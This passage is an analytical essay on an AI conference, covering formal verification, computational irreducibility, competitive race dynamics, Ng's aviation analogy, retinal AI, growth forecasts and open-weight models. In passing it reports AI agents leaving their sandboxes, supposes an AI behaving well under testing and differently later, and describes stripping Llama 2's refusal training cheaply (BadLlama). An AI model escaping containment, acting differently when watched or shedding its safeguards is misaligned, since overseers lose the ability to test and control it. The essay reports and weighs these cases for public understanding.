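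Since then AI has made proofs much easier to find. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on tasks in which a person supplies the specification and the AI writes both the code and the proof. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. The best single models managed 68, 31 and 18 per cent respectively. Tegmark, a co-author, reported that success on the easier job of verifying existing Dafny code rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The earlier figure is one model's score, while the later one combines several models' results. The best single model reached 89 per cent, which is a fairer comparison and still a large improvement. By late 2026 AI had also written machine-checked proofs of mathematical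 problems that had been open for decades.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. They were right to expect fast progress on both. Specifications have not become easier to write in the same way. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that had changed in translation from another language. The proofs were valid but did not establish what the task's author wanted. When a specification was weak, the models wrote a trivial program that met it. A better prover will not fix weak specifications and may find the trivial program faster.

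Most of the tasks also needed fewer than 100 lines of code. The Dafny test does not cover repairing specifications or proving properties of whole software projects, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Tegmark's group has taken on a larger project, Signal, which he said in November 2025 would be the first formally verified messaging app. Signal suits the method because cryptographers can already state precisely who should be able to read a message. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for an AI agent to behave safely in the world.

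### Wolfram on computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, doubted that people could predict powerful AI at all. Much of his talk, which he published as *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything* (2023), was about his theory of physics, in which simple rules applied repeatedly to tiny elements of space produce the universe. His point about AI does not depend on this theory, which few physicists have adopted.

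The point depends on computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome can be found only by running every step. A well-known example of his is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell is black (1) or white (0). In the next row a cell is black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

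```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Under a simpler rule, a cell turns black whenever it or either neighbour was black, and anyone can predict that a thousand steps will produce a block of 2,001 black cells. Wolfram holds that Rule 30 allows no such shortcut, and that the only way to learn the colour of the middle cell after a million steps is to run them all. He thinks this is common, and said in *Mining the Computational Universe* that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as a system can be.

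Wolfram saw a dilemma for AI in this. If people let AIs use their full computational power, "we won't be able to predict what they'll do", but constraining AIs to make them predictable limits what they can do for people. Even a constitution for AI would have consequences that its writers could not foresee. Wolfram was fairly relaxed about this, because people already live with nature, which they cannot fully predict either. The comparison is too comforting if Tegmark is right about the danger, because an AI could look for weaknesses in people's defenses, which nature does not do.

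Tegmark's proposal is compatible with irreducibility, because people can prove things about a process that they cannot predict. In Rule 30, the pattern grows by exactly one cell to the left at every step. The cell just outside its left edge always has white on its left and black on its right, so the rule turns it black, and cells further out stay white. That proof covers every row, including rows nobody will ever compute. Similarly, an engineer might prove that an AI program never opens certain files, even if the engineer doesn't know what else the program will do.

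The proposal does become narrower. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. Tegmark's chips would avoid this problem by running only programs that came with a proof, but they would also reject some safe and useful programs, which is the drawback Wolfram described. Irreducibility is a more serious problem for specifications about consequences. A proof can limit which files an AI opens or which motors it moves, but guaranteeing that its actions will not hurt anybody next year requires forecasting the world.

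Wolfram's suggestion was closer to Tegmark's than their tones implied. He wanted a language model to turn a rough request into code in the Wolfram Language, which his company sells, so that a person could read the code before relying on it. Tegmark also wanted readable code, but he did not want to rely on the reader to find the mistakes.

### Boeree's competition trap

Even a perfect method of proof would help only if companies used it, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the law to require every supplier of powerful chips to use it. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player with a degree in physics, explained why companies might not do so voluntarily. She described the competition trap, in which competitors each act sensibly but all end up worse off. She also calls the trap Moloch, after a god. In the story she told, a cult sacrificed children to him in the hope of victory.

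One of Boeree's examples was the beauty filter, which uses AI to improve a face in a photograph. Influencers use filters to gain followers, as Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* recounts. Once all of them do, none has an advantage, but young people compare themselves with faces that do not exist. News editors also compete by writing alarming headlines, and lose their readers' trust. In an interview that Topol published as *Liv Boeree*, she compared the trap to a stadium where a few people at the front stand up for a better view. Everyone behind them has to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing with no better view than before.

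In AI, companies sacrifice time for safety testing. A chief executive may want to go slowly but speeds up for fear that a less careful rival will release a powerful system first. Boeree quoted one chief executive, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, without naming him. He had said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." The remark reminded her of how she thought in her early twenties, when she was learning poker. She considered that attitude fine in a game with clear limits that everybody has chosen to play, but alarming in people building AGI. She did not think better people would be enough, though, because even an enlightened chief executive would face the same rivals.

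Boeree acknowledged that if aligning powerful AI were trivially easy, competition would simply bring the benefits sooner, but she said she had not seen a convincing argument that it was.

The table illustrates the disagreement between Boeree and Sutskever, who expected fear of AGI to make companies cooperate. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers are invented. Each pair lists A's result first and B's second, and higher is better.

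| Choices | Racing always pays | Restraint pays if both choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the middle column, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so they fall into Boeree's trap: both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. In the right-hand column, winning the race is worth less, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built. A then prefers to hold back if B does (4 against 3), but still prefers to race if B races.

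Sutskever's optimism depends on companies being in the right-hand column and trusting each other. Fear of AGI can move them into that column without getting them to cooperate. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Cooperation is harder with more rivals. If A has five, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, and one racer is enough to spoil the result, the chance that all five hold back is only about 33 per cent.

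### Her remedies, and what became of the companies' promises

Boeree said countries had escaped such traps before, when they agreed to protect the ozone layer and reduce nuclear weapons. Smart regulation might help with AI. In the table's middle column, a 2-point fine for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. But she thought the companies themselves had the most influence. She wanted their leaders to give up some of their own success for the common good, and the companies to compete on security and alignment work.

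This is the weakest part of her talk. When Boeree posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for comments, a researcher who works on alignment and game theory replied that leaders who refused to race might just be fired. On this view, how much leaders lose by holding back matters more, which is closer to Boeree's own advice to change the game and not blame the players. Anthropic has some experience of such losses. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but chose to wait, with what he thought were real commercial consequences.

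Boeree gave the laboratories some credit for their promises, though Topol recalled her warning that they were so far only words. OpenAI had promised in July 2023 that, over four years, it would use 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling superintelligence. The team responsible, which Sutskever and Jan Leike led, lasted less than a year. When Leike left, he said the team had struggled to get computing power.

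Anthropic's promise was more successful at first. Its responsible scaling policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and Amodei said the other companies followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. This was the sort of competition Boeree had hoped for, but the companies later made their promises easier to abandon. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while others continued.

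Both changes make a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do. That is reasonable if the right-hand column describes the industry, because a company that expects others to race should not hold back alone. But one careless competitor can then release the rest from their promises.

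## Andrew Ng's case for more AI, and the talks on medicine, growth and open models

Andrew Ng, who had opened the conference that morning, thought the world needed much more AI, while Boeree and Tegmark wanted AI companies to slow down. He called AI "the new electricity", a technology that would improve nearly everything people do. He said people once feared that electricity would electrocute them or burn down their houses, but few would now give up light, heat and refrigeration to avoid the danger.

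Ng argued that human intelligence is expensive, so only the wealthy can hire a specialist who thinks at length about one patient, or a tutor who takes the time to understand one child. He thought AI could make such help cheap for everybody, and Sutskever had the same hope for an AGI doctor. According to the transcript in *TED英文文稿* (2024), Ng then responded to fears that AI will amplify humanity's worst impulses, take people's jobs or wipe everyone out. He regarded AI's flaws as engineering problems, and thought engineers were already solving them.

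### Human feedback and bias

Language models learn prejudices from the text they train on. Ng said that a newly trained model asked to fill the gap in "The ___ was a CEO" tends to produce "man". Developers can correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first answers many such questions in different ways, and people give high scores to "man" or "woman" and low scores to a slur or to nonsense such as "airplane". Human scores are expensive, so the developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. The language model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

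Ng said training on human feedback significantly reduces bias, but that is only partly true. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models text in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the writer. Models trained on human feedback described Black people favourably when the question mentioned race, but still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, the models sentenced to death 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English. People who score answers one at a time will notice a slur, but they won't notice a five-point difference that only appears across thousands of decisions.

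### Jobs and the radiologists

Ng argued that AI automates tasks, and that most jobs consist of many tasks. His example was radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI might take over radiologists' work within five years, but seven years later it was still far from doing so. Ng explained that X-rays had turned out to be harder to interpret than they looked, and that radiologists also take patients' histories and plan treatment. He expected companies to use AI mainly to grow, because there is a limit to how much they can save by cutting costs. He accepted that some people would lose their jobs and need a safety net and new skills.

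His example has held up well. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and that vacancies were at an all-time high. But Ng's argument works only while AI can do some, but not all, of a job's tasks. An AGI could by definition do all the cognitive ones. If Legg is right about 2028, the demand for radiologists so far is weak evidence of demand in the 2030s.

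### Whether AI can become safe as aviation did

Ng said he did not see how AI could wipe out humanity. He had sought out people who worried about it, some of whom feared that a malicious person would use AI to make a biological weapon, and others that AI would cause human extinction inadvertently, as people have done to other species. He found their arguments vague, and thought they mostly came down to "It could happen". He admitted that he could not prove superintelligent AI would be safe, because that would mean proving a negative. Tegmark hoped to provide this kind of proof. But Ng argued that people already control corporations and nation states, which are far more powerful than any individual. He also compared AI to aeroplanes, which nobody fully controls, since wind and turbulence push them about and pilots make mistakes. Early aircraft killed many people, and engineers learned from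 the crashes until most passengers could board without fear.

Ng was right about aviation. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, so flying became about 39 times safer.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how this happened. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. The British authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it burst. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, and later airliners had stronger cabins. The method worked because each crash destroyed only one aircraft, left investigators with wreckage to study, and gave regulators a reason to ground the rest.

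Many AI failures are like this. Ng mentioned fatal crashes of self-driving cars, an algorithm that crashed the stock market in 2010 and software that led to unfair prison sentences. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, after its agents left their sandboxes, also fit his account, because the company found a problem while it was small and changed its practices.

The comparison fails for the accident that most worries Tegmark and Yudkowsky. If a superintelligent system took control, or a pathogen designed with AI killed most people, nobody would be in a position to investigate and build a better version. Smaller accidents could still teach engineers how to avoid the large one, but only if both have similar causes. They might not, because a capable AI might behave well while it is weak or being tested and differently later, whereas metal fatigues the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

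Aviation is also an odd example for an opponent of pauses. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019, and the American authorities kept it grounded for 20 months. Ng could fairly distinguish the two cases, since the regulators were responding to crashes, whereas the 2023 pause letter called on laboratories to stop before anything comparable had happened. But regulators also make manufacturers show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and Ng proposed nothing similar for AI in his talk.

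His views have changed little since. In *The world needs more intelligence* he complained that large businesses had frightened the public, and suggested asking anyone worried about AI whether the world would be better off with more intelligence or less. Someone can answer "more" and still want AI to have to pass tests, as airliners do. In June 2024 Ng opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. He argued that safety depends on how people use a technology. His example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so it makes little sense to ask whether the motor itself is safe. This argument is less convincing for AI agents, which choose many of their own steps. At the start of 2026 he was still arguing that people exaggerated how close AGI was, and he proposed a harder test for it, in which an AI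 would have to do several days of work as well as a skilled person.

### Topol on what AI can see in a retina

Eric Topol offered much better evidence than Ng that more AI would do good. In *Can AI catch what doctors miss?*, he argued that AI can interpret medical images at least as well as experts, and can also find things in them that people cannot see. His most striking example was the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. A specialist looking at a photograph of one can only guess the patient's sex, but Topol said AI gets it right 97 per cent of the time.

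The 0.97 figure comes from a Google study, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a neural network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999. The figure is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman, not the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

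| What the network predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.97 |
| Age | Within 3.3 years on average |
| Whether the patient smoked | 0.71 |
| A major cardiac event within five years | 0.70 |

The network was therefore much worse at predicting illness than at telling men from women. A patient's age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking habits alone predict cardiac events with a score of 0.72. Adding the photograph raised this to 0.73. The retina contains information that doctors cannot see, but at least in this study, most of the useful part could also be learned by asking a few questions and measuring blood pressure.

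Researchers have since looked for many other conditions in the retina. The Hospitalist reported that AI may detect Alzheimer's disease this way, and that Topol thought it might also reveal kidney disease, liver and gallbladder disease, and calcium in the heart's arteries. These findings are still mostly about prediction, and researchers need trials to learn whether patients benefit.

The clearest trial result on AI and the retina is about convenience. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye test during an ordinary clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been tested, against 22 per cent of the others. Specialists can also detect the damage the AI was looking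 for, but most of the young people referred to one had not gone.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. In January 2026 the researchers reported a more important result, the number of women who developed cancer between screenings, which often means that the screening missed it. There were 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI was no worse. No trial yet seems to have shown that people live longer because AI found hidden signs of disease in their retinas.

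In Utah, medical AI now does more than read images. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. The pilot is far from Sutskever's AGI doctor, but loosening supervision gradually is close to the approach implied by Ng's aviation comparison, because a mistake with an acne cream is easy to notice and correct.

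### Wood's forecast of 6 to 9 per cent growth

Ng expected AI to bring "tremendous growth" but gave no figure. Cathie Wood, who runs ARK Invest, gave several. Her firm's funds buy shares in the sort of company she expects to benefit from AI, so she gains if investors believe her.

Wood, in *Why AI Will Spark Exponential Economic Growth*, predicted that growth in the world economy, after inflation, would rise from 2 to 3 per cent a year to between 6 and 9 per cent. At 2.5 per cent an economy takes 28 years to double, and at 7.5 per cent it takes less than ten. She attached no single date to the acceleration but spoke of the next five to ten years. She had two main reasons:

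- Five technologies were developing together: AI, robotics, energy storage, blockchain and the reading of genes and other biological molecules. In the early 1900s there had been three, the telephone, electricity and the car. She said such periods had often multiplied growth by three to five.
- The world's billion or so knowledge workers, who earned about $32 trillion a year, would become four times as productive.

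The second assumption is enough to produce her forecast if it comes true quickly. If pay roughly measures what these workers produce, quadrupling their output would add $96 trillion to a world economy that she put at a little over $100 trillion, almost doubling it. That means growth of about 7 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but only about 3.4 per cent if it takes twenty. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast companies change the way they work, which she did not discuss.

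Her example was the robotaxi, which she thought could bring in $8 trillion to $10 trillion a year within five to ten years, equivalent to nearly a tenth of the world's 2023 output. She also predicted that the market value of companies with disruptive technologies would grow by 40 per cent a year, from $13 trillion to more than $200 trillion. That would take about eight years, and Fortune (2023) reported that ARK expected it by 2030.

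By the end of 2026 the acceleration had not begun, though some of her deadlines were still years away. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. She had also expected prices to fall and thought the Federal Reserve was wrong to keep fighting inflation, but American consumer prices kept rising in both years.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated on 9 November that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small for such a large boom because much of the equipment is imported, and imports do not count towards a country's output. The total is about 0.6 per cent if it includes the extra spending by people who feel richer because share prices have risen. Even if that whole increase had come in a single year, it would be only a fifth of the smallest acceleration Wood predicted. The increase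 also comes from building and paying for AI, whereas she expected growth from using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Wood has barely changed her forecast. At a panel in May 2026, transcribed as Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), she expected American growth to reach 6 to 8 per cent over the following five years. Austan Goolsbee, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, said he would welcome that growth, but pointed out that people who expect to be rich later spend more now. That could overheat the economy before productivity rises, and the central bank might have to raise interest rates rather than cut them, as Wood hoped it would.

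Other panelists drew less optimistic lessons from electricity than Ng had. Zoe Cruz, a former president of Morgan Stanley, noted that many businesses took 20 to 40 years to adapt to it. The analyst Benedict Evans added that supplying electricity is not very profitable. If developers end up charging for AI by the amount used, as utilities do for electricity, it could be as useful as Ng and Wood expect without making the developers' shareholders rich.

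### Liang and Meeker on open models

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more concerned with who could examine AI than with how much of it there would be. According to Dücker, he recalled how openly researchers worked on language models when he was a doctoral student. By 2023 private companies led the field and published little. Outsiders could not find out a model's training data, its environmental impact, the working conditions of the people who helped build it, the risks the company had considered or whose values the company had trained it to follow. The question of values matters for RLHF because somebody has to choose the people who score the answers and tell them what to reward.

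OpenAI was his obvious example. It made openness part of its brand when it started, but Chatham House notes that by February 2023 it was saying it had been wrong about openness. The French company Mistral began as an open laboratory in 2023 but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year.

Liang wanted the public to help develop AI. Artists and writers would get credit for the work that models learn from, and many more people would have a say in a model's values. He hoped open projects would challenge the leading companies as Wikipedia had challenged the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's success suggests that volunteers would contribute, but paying for a leading AI model would be harder because it needs far more computing power than an encyclopedia.

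Secrecy also makes it hard to know how good a model is. Liang told Air Street Press that of 30 major language models he and colleagues had examined, only nine came with enough information to judge whether the test questions were in their training data. In one set of programming problems, for instance, GPT-4 solved all those published before 2021 and none of the newer ones.

Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, explained why "open" is a confusing word for AI. Programmers write software as source code, and anybody who has the code can read it, change it and rebuild the program. A model has no source code in this sense. It consists of weights, the numbers that training sets, and nobody can read those as a programmer reads code. A developer can release different parts:

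| Released | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Online access only | GPT-4 | Use the model on the company's terms |
| Weights | Llama 3 | Run the model on their own computers, change it and study its insides |
| Weights, training code and data | OLMo | Also check what the model learned from and, in principle, train it again |

The middle kind are open-weight models, which companies often call open source. Data is the hardest part to release because it is so large and because companies fear copyright lawsuits. Meeker said in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* that she did not really know of any model she would call fully open, though Liang would count OLMo.

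In *To trust AI, it must be open and transparent. Period*, Meeker argued that people need to know how AI works if they are to trust it, since it may screen them for a job or a medical treatment, or help decide a prison sentence. But she calls today's models black boxes, so publishing the weights does not provide the transparency she wants. Publishing the data and the training method would help more, since outsiders could then look for bias in them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes this point more harshly in a piece from the AI Now Institute (2026), arguing that companies claim the good reputation of open-source software for AI models that lack its virtues. Liang and Meeker also have stakes in the question. He co-founded Together AI, which sells computing for open models, and she wrote her essay for OSS Capital, an investor in open-source companies.

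### The dispute over safety

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. If criminals misuse an online model, its developer can close their accounts or change the model, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed this training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Human feedback, Ng's remedy for harmful answers, therefore protects against misuse of an open-weight model only if users don't undo it. His aviation method also loses grounding, one of its most important tools, because regulators cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

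Liang replied that openness is essential for safety. Researchers had used Llama's weights for safety work they might not otherwise have done, and open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Testers routinely got past the safeguards on closed models within hours. There was also little convincing evidence that open models added much to the risks from existing technology.

His point about research is strong, but his point about safeguards is weaker, because a company can repair a closed model after somebody breaks its defences. The evidence on added risk was reasonable in 2024 but has dated quickly as models have improved, and Liang himself said it would need watching. Elizabeth Seger, a specialist in AI governance, suggested to the Carnegie Council that most models could be open while developers took more care with the most capable. This seems the most sensible position, provided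 somebody can decide in advance which models are too dangerous to release.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were a few months behind the best American ones. Meeker said a few were starting to rival those of the big American companies, which offered their leading models almost entirely as online services. Many businesses liked the Chinese models because they were cheap and could run on a company's own machines, which kept its data private. More than 230 companies had signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely, and a new White House framework for AI models reportedly left out open-weight models. Liang was building Marin, a platform where researchers develop models entirely in the open. If the gap stays at a few months, any dangerous ability that a leading company keeps behind safeguards will probably be available in an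 open-weight model without those safeguards within a year.
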